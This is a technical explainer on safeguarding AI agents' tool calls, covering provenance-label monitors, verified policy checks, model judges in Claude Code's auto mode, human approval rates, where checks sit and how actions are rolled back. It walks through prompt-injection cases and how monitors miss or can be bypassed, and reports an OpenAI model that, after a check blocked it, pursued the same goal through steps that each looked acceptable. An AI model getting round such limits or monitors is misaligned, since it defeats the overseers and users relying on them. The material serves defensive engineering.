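Sapien is slow to start because it first writes a policy, which took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. The tests that don't use a language model take less than a millisecond per call.

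### Labels that follow data into a call

Sapien's refund policy names the call from which the recipient must come. A developer can instead label data by origin and write one rule for all data with that label. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, a monitor that does this with rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. In Datalog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". These rules are adapted from one of their examples:

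```
Untrusted(x)  :-  FromWebPage(x).
Untrusted(x)  :-  DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).

Secret(x)     :-  FromConfidentialFile(x).
Secret(x)     :-  DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).

Deny(a)       :-  SendsOutside(a), Untrusted(a), Secret(a).
```

The second line labels anything that depends on untrusted data as untrusted. An e-mail based on the agent's notes about a web page therefore gets the label too. If something depends on both untrusted and secret data, the last line blocks the agent from sending it outside the company, because a hidden instruction may have caused the agent to send the secret.

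To apply such rules, FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. FORGE cannot determine which parts of the input the language model used, so it links the model's output to the whole input. After the agent reads even one web page, everything it does counts as untrusted for as long as the page's text remains in the conversation.

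Suppose Priya asks the agent to read a news page and e-mail a summary to Dana, whose address she gives. A rule that blocks every e-mail from an agent that has read untrusted text would block this one. A rule that checks where the recipient's address came from could allow it, because the address came from Priya.

| Where the address came from | Rule for the whole input | Rule for the address |
|---|---|---|
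| Priya's message, but the agent has also read a web page | Refuse | Allow |
| The web page | Refuse | Refuse |

Palumbo and colleagues compared the two approaches on AgentDojo. They used the rules of an earlier system, FIDES, to examine the whole input, and their own rules to examine individual arguments. Under their rules, a recipient must come from the user's request, the operator's records or another trusted source. The user must also have asked for that kind of action, such as deleting or cancelling something, and in most cases the agent must act on the right target.

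If the user says "delete the largest file", the request doesn't contain the file's name, so FORGE works out the largest file from the listing the agent received and compares it with the agent's choice. But after the deletion, the next file would be the largest in a new listing, and the agent could keep deleting files. FORGE therefore refuses the deletion if the largest file in any of the run's listings is not the one the agent chose.

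The table gives results for an agent running on GPT-4o. In all four conditions, the harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence against injected instructions. The last column leaves out attacks in which FORGE blocked every harmful call.

| Enforced rules | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Allowlist of tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
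| Labels on the whole input | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| Labels on individual arguments | 62.5% | 0.2% |

Labelling individual arguments stopped about as many attacks as labelling the whole input and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. The argument-level rules refused at least one call in 151 of the 485 runs without an attack, compared with 287 for the whole-input rules. The two sets of rules also differ in other ways, but the argument-level rules' additional checks on actions and targets can only add refusals, so they don't explain the advantage. The agent still completed far fewer tasks than it did without enforced rules. It used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer ones may cope better with refusals.

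Tracing an address is simple if it appears word for word in the request, but other values are harder to trace. A user who writes that they owe two months' rent at $850 has authorised a payment of $1,700 without mentioning that number. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, a guardrail that can handle this case without attaching labels to data. It uses a language model to identify which arguments should come from the context, then to look for evidence for each one in the user's request and the results of earlier calls. The recipient of an e-mail needs such evidence, but the body doesn't, because the user expects the agent to write it.

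ProvenanceGuard was tested on runs from WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, with 11 language models doing the checking. On average, it missed 18.7% of the runs in which the agent had taken a wrong action, while a single prompt asking the model for a verdict missed 32.4%. It also interrupted fewer of the successful runs, 13.0% compared with 31.2%.

ProvenanceGuard is meant to catch agents' honest mistakes and offers little protection when someone deceives the agent. It accepts the result of any earlier tool call as evidence, so an address from a web page that anyone can edit would justify sending an e-mail there. FORGE's rules would block that address unless the operator had listed the page as a trusted source.

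### Proving that the check follows its policy

A monitor is a program and can have bugs, so it may allow a call that its policy forbids. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, rule out one source of such errors by writing the policy and the program that applies it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. LEANGUARD decides like this:

```
allow  =  at least one permit applies to the call
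          and every requirement that applies is met
          and no prohibition applies
          and no rule failed for lack of usable data
```

LEANGUARD refuses a call when it lacks a fact it needs. Its rules can refer to the previous event, to something that happened at least once, or to a condition that has held since a certain event. For example, a rule might let the agent cancel an order only if it has already looked up that order.

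In one example, an agent in an online shop reads a hidden instruction to charge the extra cost of an exchange to an attacker's gift card. LEANGUARD blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. A confirmation counts only once, and only for the exact call the customer saw.

Sankar and colleagues prove that for every policy and every history, the program allows a call only if the call satisfies the policy. Lean checks this proof when a developer builds the policy, so the check takes no time during a run. The proof doesn't show that the rules express what the company wants or that the facts LEANGUARD receives are true. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the screen where customers confirm, and some of its confirmations were wrong.

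The researchers tested LEANGUARD with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Without a check, at least 33 forbidden calls changed the company's data, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LEANGUARD there were none, but its design ensures this, so its effect on the agents' ordinary work is more informative.

Results on a second benchmark, DTap, show how much the outcome depends on the policy. LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The policy did not allow agents to change anything, so they failed most tasks that required a change. The telephone company's tasks rarely required one, and agents completed about 75% of its legitimate tasks with or without LEANGUARD. The success rate of direct attacks there fell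 from 55.1% to 2.4%.

### What to tell an agent after a refusal

A monitor can simply refuse a call, or it can also tell the agent which rule the call broke and what might help, such as asking the customer to confirm. Sankar and colleagues compared the two on τ²-bench:

| | No check | Refusal only | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
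| Different actions refused | – | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

Without feedback, agents often repeated the same call. Feedback reduced this repetition and helped agents meet the missing requirement. It probably also helped them complete more tasks, but the gain of two percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The low figures in the last row are less discouraging than they look, because the agent should never have carried out many of the refused actions.

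The drawback of a bare refusal is clearer, since agents completed about 53 fewer tasks than without a check. The check prevented forbidden changes in roughly 28 runs. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm a forbidden change does compared with an unfinished task.

Palumbo and colleagues found a benefit with stronger models. They ran the shop and airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FORGE explained its refusals. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. They didn't test refusals without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

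Feedback can help only if the agent has something else to try. On Toolathlon, agents found an acceptable call within one retry after 84% of Sapien's refusals. On AgentDojo, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals. Tiffany and colleagues explain that most of the AgentDojo refusals blocked the change the user had asked for, such as a new amount for a scheduled payment. When the policy was wrong about that change, the agent had no other way to make it, so it repeated the call or gave up.

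When a call fails a test, Sapien's feedback includes the test's code. An agent under an attacker's control can see from that code what it would have to change to get past the test. The worst-case figures already include this risk, because the model playing the attacker had the whole policy.

LEANGUARD could also correct a refused call. Its repair function tries small changes to the arguments until it can prove that the policy allows the call. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 refusals that were due to an argument's value, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 of the 88 cases, the change sent a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran the function only on recorded refusals, so no agent has yet received a corrected call. The proof shows only that the policy allows the call, so a corrected refund may still not be the one the customer wants.

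### Vague requests and faulty rules

All these systems depend on a clear request. If the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob and the user writes "reply to Bob", Sapien permits a reply to either. An attacker could exploit this by writing to the user under the name Bob.

ProvenanceGuard tries to detect such requests. It prompts the language model to judge whether the context supports more than one action, without showing the model the agent's proposed call. If the context supports several, ProvenanceGuard blocks the call so that the user can clarify. If the agent in the Meyer run had tried to delete customer 17 directly after the search, when customer 71 fitted the surname equally well, this check could have stopped it.

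She and her colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard on 148 runs in which an agent had gone wrong, mostly after a vague request. It missed 2.1% of them on average, compared with 44.3% for the single prompt. It also interrupted 14.5% of the runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong, compared with 10.9% for the single prompt. There were only 34 such runs, too few to show whether the difference is real.

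The generated policy may be wrong even when the request is clear. In one of Sapien's tests, the policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", so the agent couldn't complete the task. In another, the generator misspelt the name of an argument, which left the real argument unrestricted. The user would notice the first mistake because the task fails, but might never learn of the second. A program could catch the misspelling by comparing the policy with the tool's definition, but this check wouldn't catch a policy based on a misreading of the request.

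FORGE's rules are fixed before the agent starts, so people can review them, but they may not cover everything that matters in a particular request. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted a highly rated hotel in Paris below a certain price. The attacker told the agent to book the most expensive hotel for the same dates. FORGE allowed the booking in a few runs because the hotel came from a trusted catalogue and no rule compared its price with the user's limit.

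The record of origins may also have gaps. If FORGE fails to link a note to the web page it came from, the note loses its "untrusted" label and the rules treat it as harmless. An unnecessary link does less damage because it only causes extra refusals. Some actions may bypass the monitor.

Writing rules by hand takes considerable work. For τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean to cover 43 tools, and for DTap they reviewed descriptions of 199 tools. A language model drafted the τ²-bench rules and people corrected them. Two of the rules were stricter than the companies' written policies and were the only reason for 164 refusals. Sapien avoids this work by generating a policy for every request, but then nobody reviews it. Reviewed rules are probably worth the effort for payments, deletions and other actions that can do lasting damage, since one rule can serve thousands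 of requests.

Some tools are too general for any of these rules. The arguments of `send_money` include the recipient and the amount, but a tool that runs any Python program takes only the program's code, which makes its effects hard to predict. Tiffany and colleagues removed such a tool from Toolathlon for all the agents they compared. Developers using rules like theirs may first have to replace general tools with narrower ones.

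## Who makes the check, and where and when it runs

Some agents need a general tool to do their job. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs shell commands, so a person or another model has to judge the calls that fixed rules don't settle. Claude Code originally asked the user before running most commands or changing files. In March 2026 Anthropic described auto mode, in which a second language model decides instead, and in August it began making this the default.

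### A model as judge

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most tool calls never reach the judge. Read-only tools run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review through version control. The judge decides on the rest, including shell commands and web requests. Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal data outside the company.

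The judge receives only part of the trajectory. Suppose Priya asks for the e-mail to Dana without giving an address:

```
passed on   user          "Send Dana the Q3 summary."
passed on   tool call     fetch_page("northfield.example/contacts")
removed     tool result   the text of the page
removed     agent         "This is clearly the address Priya means."
passed on   tool call     send_email(to="dana@northfield.example", ...)
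```

The harness removes the agent's own text so that the agent can't persuade the judge to approve a call. It removes tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. But the judge then can't check whether the page contained Dana's address or the agent made it up. A monitor that records where data came from, such as FORGE, could check this.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's text and the tool results to what the judge received, but the judge then did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. This fits the earlier finding that harmless Wikipedia passages made guard models change their verdicts. When the judge received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

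Anthropic has since given the judge more facts about the environment. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, the harness checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the judge. The judge also receives the project's file of standing instructions.

The judge's hardest task is deciding what the user has agreed to. Its instructions treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of them. If the user says "don't push", the judge blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, so it would have had grounds to enforce a freeze like the one Lemkin declared at Replit. But the ban is lost if the harness drops the message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for users who need a guarantee.

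### How often the judge is wrong

A judge can let a harmful call through, which is a miss, or stop a proper one, which is a false alarm. Auto mode uses two stages to keep both rates low. In the first, the judge answers with a single token and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the call, it reads the same text again and reasons before it gives a final verdict. Anthropic published these error rates:

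| | False alarms in 10,000 real calls | Misses in 52 real actions that went too far | Misses in 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more harmful calls through. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

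besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with much worse results. Its 128 scenarios varied factors such as how much a request covered and how much harm a mistake could do. Of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, auto mode missed 115 (81.0%). It also blocked 22 of 111 proper actions (19.8%). The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 misses were actions that auto mode doesn't send to the judge at all. Of the 91 harmful actions the judge did receive, it missed 64, or 70%.

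Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions, while the stress test used constructed ones, so the two miss rates may differ. A company whose users often give vague instructions can probably expect a miss rate well above 17%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with an attacker hiding instructions in what the agent reads. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the result is little evidence of how well the judge blocks attacks.

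The automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cut the success rate of the same attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has released a newer version of the reviewer since the test.

### Asking a person

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic. Careful users would also approve 97% if that share of the requested actions were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they read them, though they may reject a plan for reasons other than safety.

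Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers also became less attentive with practice, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

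| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. A person who sees only a few doubtful calls might add more, but the experiment didn't test that.

The comparison probably makes auto mode look better than it is. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake. A clearly dangerous command is also easier to catch for a model whose mistakes are mostly about consent. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is too low for developers to rely on routine prompts to stop dangerous commands.

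Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

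Permission prompts can also drive people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Without a model judge, many of these users would have no check at all. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes important changes to live systems.

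### From an error rate to a day's work

A small false-alarm rate can produce many interruptions, because agents make so many calls:

```
false alarms per day = harmless calls checked per day × false-alarm rate
```

Suppose 20 developers' agents make 6,000 harmless calls a day that need a verdict, and a person spends 30 seconds on each false alarm. The number of calls and the time are invented, but the rates come from the tests above.

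| Check | False-alarm rate | Requests per day | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, both stages | 0.4% | 24 | 12 minutes |
| Auto mode, first stage alone | 8.5% | 510 | 4 hours 15 minutes |
| Auto mode in the stress test | 19.8% | 1,188 | 9 hours 54 minutes |
| A person approves every call | all calls | 6,000 | 50 hours |

At 0.4%, each developer gets about one unnecessary request a day. At 8.5%, each gets about 25.

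The second stage raises the share of alarms that are real, too. If the agents also make six harmful calls a day, both stages together catch about five of them, and roughly one alarm in six is real. With the first stage alone, about one in 90 is real. Someone who has just approved dozens of harmless calls in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

Auto mode avoids many requests to the user by returning refusals to the agent, which can then look for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a refusal.

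### Where the check sits

Even an accurate judge can check only the actions that pass through the point where it runs. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and work out which of them a check could cover from each of eight placements. A gateway is a separate program between the harness and the servers that provide its tools. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs go through it to open files, start other programs and use the network.

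| Placement | Routes checked, of 15 | What the check can see |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for web tool servers | 1 | Content of each request |
| The same, with other network traffic blocked | 1, and 1 more blocked | Content of each request |
| The same, also handling local tool servers | 3, and 1 more blocked | Content of each request |
| The harness's permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session context |
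| Permission system and gateway together | 5 | Both of the above |
| Rule engine inside the harness | 5 | Values of the arguments |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and which program acted |

The counts leave out routes where the answer depends on how a company has set up its systems.

A check in the kernel covers the most routes but has the least information about each action. For the e-mail to Dana, a gateway could read the recipient and the attachment's name, and the harness could also look up what Priya had asked for. The kernel could detect that a program opened the file and connected to a server, but it has no record of the tool's name or the session, so a check there couldn't determine who had asked for the e-mail or why. The kernel also records the activity of programs unrelated to the agent.

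Adding a gateway to the permission system makes more information available but doesn't cover any more routes. The kernel and the harness complement each other better, because the harness can check the one route that the kernel can't observe. Together they cover 14 routes, and whether they cover the remaining one depends on the set-up.

These counts come mostly from analysis of the designs. Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the 15 routes, using a fixed list of 15 actions and no language model. The results agreed with the analysis for those routes, except that the kernel product they tested checked only seven of the 15 actions, fewer than its position would allow.

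"Checked" means only that an action passed a point where a verdict was possible. A badly written rule can still allow an action that should be blocked. The counts also don't reflect how often agents use each route. If a company's agent works only through web tool servers, a gateway that checks only that route may cover everything the agent does. Toyoda and colleagues found that most of the products they classified use placements with narrow coverage, so a developer should compare a product's placement with the routes the agent uses.

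Agents that delegate work to other agents need checks in more than one place. The first agent's instruction looks to the second agent like a request from the user, so a judge given only the second agent's session may treat everything in it as authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task before delegation, each action during the work, and the finished report before the first agent reads it.

### Before, alongside or after

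A check has to finish before the action if it is to prevent it. OpenAI's *Guardrails* documents a default setting that doesn't ensure this. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, a check on the user's request runs alongside the model unless the developer changes the setting. With invented times, a request that the agent should refuse might go like this:

```
0.0 s   the request arrives; the check and the model both start
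1.2 s   the model proposes delete_customer(id=17)
1.3 s   the database removes the row
2.0 s   the check reaches its verdict: stop
```

The kit then halts the run, but the agent has already deleted the customer's record. If the developer makes the check blocking, the model starts only after the request passes. This prevents the deletion but adds two seconds to every legitimate request.

A developer can avoid part of this delay by letting the model start immediately and holding only the calls that change something. In the example, the harness would hold the deletion for 0.8 seconds until the verdict arrived. Harmless steps, such as searching for the customer, could go ahead in the meantime.

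OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the effect. A check on the user's request runs only for the first agent in a chain, while a check on a tool, called a tool guardrail, runs every time that tool is called. Tool guardrails cover functions the developer has defined, but not OpenAI's hosted tools or its built-in shell tool.

A person may still be able to stop a tool call after it has started. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing agents, lets an operator cancel a call in progress, according to the institute's *Agent Intervention*. But cancelling a deletion partway through doesn't restore the rows it has already removed.

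A check that runs after an action can use facts that weren't available beforehand. In the Meyer run, it could count the 42 orders that disappeared along with the customer and alert someone while a recent copy of the database still existed. For tools that only read, a check after execution may still prevent harm, because instructions planted in a web page, for example, become dangerous only when the agent reads them. OpenAI's tool guardrails can replace a tool's result before the model receives it. Claude Code adds a warning to suspicious results and passes them on.

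### One action or the whole sequence

A check before every call can still miss the combined effect of many calls. A support agent may properly look up one customer's record, but 5,000 lookups in a night amount to copying the customer list. A rule can limit the number of lookups if someone anticipates this danger.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed to work alone for very long periods took sequences of actions that the company's checks hadn't anticipated. When staff began to use it, the model often kept trying after a restriction stopped it, whereas earlier models had given up. In one run, after a check blocked its attempt, the model pursued the same goal through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model.

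Before restoring limited access, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better on long tasks and added a monitor that reads the trajectory as the model works. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a limit set by the user or OpenAI. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases, but it gives no numbers. The model also didn't always take the same actions in the replays. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

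Reading the whole trajectory takes a lot of computation. In a run of 1,000 steps of 500 tokens each, a monitor that rereads everything at each step processes about 250 million tokens. One that rereads everything after every 50 steps processes about 5 million, but the agent may take up to 49 further steps before the monitor detects a problem. Storing text that the model has already processed reduces the computation for both.

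A sensible approach is to check each call that could do lasting damage before it runs, and also to review the sequence of calls at intervals. The reviews can find patterns that nobody wrote a rule for, and the checks limit what the agent can do between reviews.

### When no verdict arrives

A model judge can time out, and a server can go down. The harness must then allow the call, refuse it or wait.

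OpenAI's materials differ on what should happen when a check can't run. Its Guardrails library, an add-on for its agent kit and other software, lets the run continue by default but raises an error in strict mode. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls the default "fail-safe" mode, although engineers often use that term for a system that stops when something breaks. For agents that do authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to refuse the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

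Claude Code refuses a call when the server that checks it returns no decision. According to Anthropic's documentation, it can also stop the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row.

Suppose the judge fails to answer for 1% of calls, harmless and harmful alike, at the company with 6,000 harmless and six harmful calls a day. Refusing the unanswered calls would block about 60 harmless ones a day, more than twice as many as the judge's false alarms. Allowing them would let one harmful call through unchecked about every 17 days, while the judge already misses about one a day at Anthropic's published rate. For calls that do little damage, allowing them may be the better choice.

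If the judge is down for as long as an hour in an eight-hour day, the harness has to allow or refuse about 750 calls without a verdict. Refusing them all would nearly stop the agents, while allowing them all would let every deletion and payment in that hour through unchecked. The harness can instead let searches and other reversible work continue, and refuse or hold anything that would be hard to undo.

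Holding a call until a person reviews it avoids both errors if someone is available. OpenAI's kit can save the state of a paused run, so the run can continue when a person answers hours later. In Inspect, a run can be left waiting on an agent's question until someone connects with a program that can display it, so a single question may stop an overnight run for the whole night.

The circumstances can also change during the wait. If Priya approves the e-mail to Dana at nine and the company declares a freeze at ten, the harness shouldn't rely on her approval to send it at eleven. It should recheck whether there is a freeze, along with any other facts the verdict depended on, immediately before it makes the tool call.

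## What can be undone, and by what means

Some wrong actions get past every check. For example, the judge in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of the test actions that went too far. When a wrong action gets through, a developer has to undo it, and how well that works depends on what the action changed and what the harness saved beforehand.

### Three operations called rollback

Suppose an agent has reserved a flight and a hotel for a business trip, and then the car rental fails. People use the word "rollback" for three different operations:

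- Restoring the agent. The harness returns the conversation, plan and memory to a point before the trip. Both reservations still exist, but the agent has no record of them.
- Reversing a partly completed workflow. The harness goes back through the steps it has logged and cancels the hotel and the flight.
- Repairing an effect on an outside system. A week after a completed run, someone finds that the hotel booking has the wrong dates. The hotel keeps its own records under its own rules, so the developer can only ask it for a change.

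Reversing a workflow often includes repairing outside systems, which restoring the agent never does. *Agent libOS* (2026) compares earlier systems for recovering long-running programs and concludes that a local transaction or log is not enough to handle outside effects. Those systems also rely on something like a compensating action or a lasting record of which requests have already taken effect.

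Research on agents has paid little attention to rollback of any kind. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next and found a rollback mechanism in 27 of them, or 6%. The count includes any rollback mechanism, so it doesn't show how many of the 27 can do more than restore an agent's memory. The 435 works also include benchmarks, studies of failures and older papers that define terms, which wouldn't be expected to have a rollback function. The 6% is therefore a better measure of what researchers study than of how many agent products can undo their actions.

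### Four classes of action

Let s be the state before an action a, and let u be the best undo available. Actions then fall into four classes:

```
restorable            u(a(s)) = s
compensable           u(a(s)) differs from s only in its history
partly compensable    u(a(s)) also includes a loss, such as a fee
irreversible          no u removes the effect that matters
```

Putting back the old version of a file restores it. A full refund compensates for a payment, because the customer gets the money back, although the bank statement shows both the payment and the refund. A hotel booking is only partly compensable if the hotel charges for cancellations. A delivered e-mail is irreversible, because the sender can't make the recipient forget it.

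The same tool call can belong to different classes in different circumstances:

| Action | Circumstances | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Book a hotel | Free cancellation is still open | Compensable |
| Book a hotel | The deadline has passed and the hotel charges a fee | Partly compensable |
| Book a hotel | The guest has already stayed there | Irreversible |
| Send an e-mail | It is still in the company's outgoing queue | Restorable |
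| Send an e-mail | The recipient has it | Irreversible |
| Insert an order into a database | No person or program has used the row | Restorable |
| Insert an order into a database | The warehouse has shipped the goods | Partly compensable |

A fixed label for each tool is therefore only a starting point. The harness has to check the deadline, the fee and whether anyone has acted on the result before it relies on an undo.

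### Snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of a state. The harness uses it like this:

1. Before the agent acts, the harness saves the files, database or running programs that the action could change. Many systems save space by copying only the parts that later change.
2. The agent acts.
3. If the result is wrong, the harness stops any program that is still writing and puts the saved state back.
4. The harness compares the two states to confirm that no difference remains.

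Restoring files can be fast. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that groups an agent's changes into a transaction, so that they take effect together or not at all. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials with prerecorded failures. Rollback made up 2.9% of the total recovery time, and most of the rest was spent running the failed step and checking that the task could continue.

To snapshot a running program, the harness saves its memory as well as its files. This lets an agent return to the middle of a long calculation, but it can't restore a connection to another computer, whose state will have changed since the snapshot.

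A database can easily discard a transaction's changes until the transaction commits, which makes them permanent. After that, restoring the whole database to an earlier state would also discard other people's later changes, so it is usually better to reverse only the agent's change.

Doing so takes preparation, because an action may destroy the information that its undo requires. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore builds every tool in three parts. For a tool that deletes a database, they would be:

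```
prepare    save the table definitions and all rows
exec       delete the database
reverse    create the database again from the saved copy
```

The harness runs `prepare` immediately before `exec` to save a copy, so the deletion can be undone. CoAgent erases the copy when the agent's session commits, and after that the deletion is permanent. To correct mistakes found a week later, a developer has to keep the copies longer and pay for the storage.

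A snapshot can undo an agent's action only if the developer controls the system that the agent changes and the snapshot covers everything the action touches. Neither condition is met when the agent changes a hotel's booking system.

### Compensating actions in reverse order

When the harness can't put an old state back, it can take a new action that offsets the first. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described how to do this for a series of steps in *Sagas* (1987). They split a long transaction into smaller ones, each of which commits on its own and has a compensating transaction. With T for a step and C for its compensation:

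```
no failure         T1, T2, ..., Tn
failure at step j  T1, ..., T(j-1), then C(j-1), ..., C2, C1
```

For an agent, the procedure looks like this:

1. The developer gives each tool a compensating tool, such as `cancel_hotel` for `book_hotel`.
2. After each step, the harness logs whatever the compensation will need, such as a booking number.
3. If a step fails, the harness starts no further steps.
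4. It compensates for the completed steps, the most recent first.
5. It retries any compensation that fails, and reports those that still don't work.

The order of undoing matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a customer account and then a subscription under that account, the harness has to cancel the subscription first. Deleting the account first might leave a subscription that nobody can manage.

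Compensation works on systems the developer doesn't control, but it has drawbacks. There may be a fee, and other people can see and act on the intermediate state before the harness reverses it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions and ways to fail. An agent allowed to book hotels might not be allowed to cancel the bookings. Agent libOS likewise treats any compensation as a new operation that needs its own authorisation. This seems wise, since cancelling a booking can do as much damage as making one if the harness has the wrong booking number.

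Cloudflare, which runs websites and programs for other companies, added this pattern to its Workflows service in June 2026. A workflow there is a program made of steps. Cloudflare's *Rollback support now available in Workflows* explains that a developer can now write a rollback handler next to each step. Adapted to a hotel booking, its example looks like this:

```
await step.do(
  "book hotel",
  async () => {
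    const booking = await bookHotel(trip);
    return { bookingId: booking.id };
  },
  {
    rollback: async ({ output }) => {
      await cancelBooking(output.bookingId);
    },
    rollbackConfig: {
      retries: { limit: 3, delay: "15 seconds", backoff: "linear" },
      timeout: "2 minutes",
    },
  },
);
```

If the workflow fails, Cloudflare runs the rollback handlers in reverse order of when their steps started. In the booking example, it would retry a failed cancellation up to three times, waiting longer each time. The workflow's status shows how the rollback went, so a developer can tell a failed booking from a failed cancellation. Cloudflare gives no figures on how often the handlers succeed.

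The developer writes each step and the handler that undoes it, so no language model has to work out how to undo anything during a failure. Handlers are easy to write when the steps are known in advance. Writing them is harder when an agent chooses its steps as it goes, though a developer can still attach a handler to every tool the agent may use.

### Holding effects back

An e-mail has no useful compensation, but the harness can delay sending it until the run has succeeded. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that combines such delays with compensation. In their example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation e-mail:

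1. Atomix opens a transaction for the whole trip.
2. The agent makes the reservations. Atomix lets these calls through, because it can cancel them, and logs how to do so.
3. The agent calls the e-mail tool. Atomix stores the e-mail and tells the agent that it is in the queue.
4. When all the calls have finished, Atomix closes the transaction to further changes.
5. If everything succeeded, and the developer's own final check passes if there is one, Atomix sends the e-mail. If not, it discards the e-mail and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

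Before step 5, Atomix also waits for other agents to finish any earlier work on the same reservations. Otherwise one agent might cancel an order while another changes its delivery address. In a test with four agents and overlapping orders, locking each order only during a single call led to about five such conflicts per run, while Atomix had none in 100 runs.

Delaying an action does little harm when nobody is waiting for its effect, but the agent can't use a result that doesn't exist yet. If Atomix had held the hotel reservation back, the agent would have had no confirmation number to put in the e-mail, and someone else might have booked the room. Delay is therefore best for a run's final messages and for payments that no later step relies on.

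All outside calls must also go through the program that holds them, but an agent that can run shell commands might bypass it by sending an e-mail from the shell. And if a transaction contains two irreversible actions, the harness has to release one before the other, so if the second fails, the first cannot be undone. Mohammadi and colleagues say no program in the harness can prevent this, because the outside services would have to coordinate the two actions.

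### One run, undone

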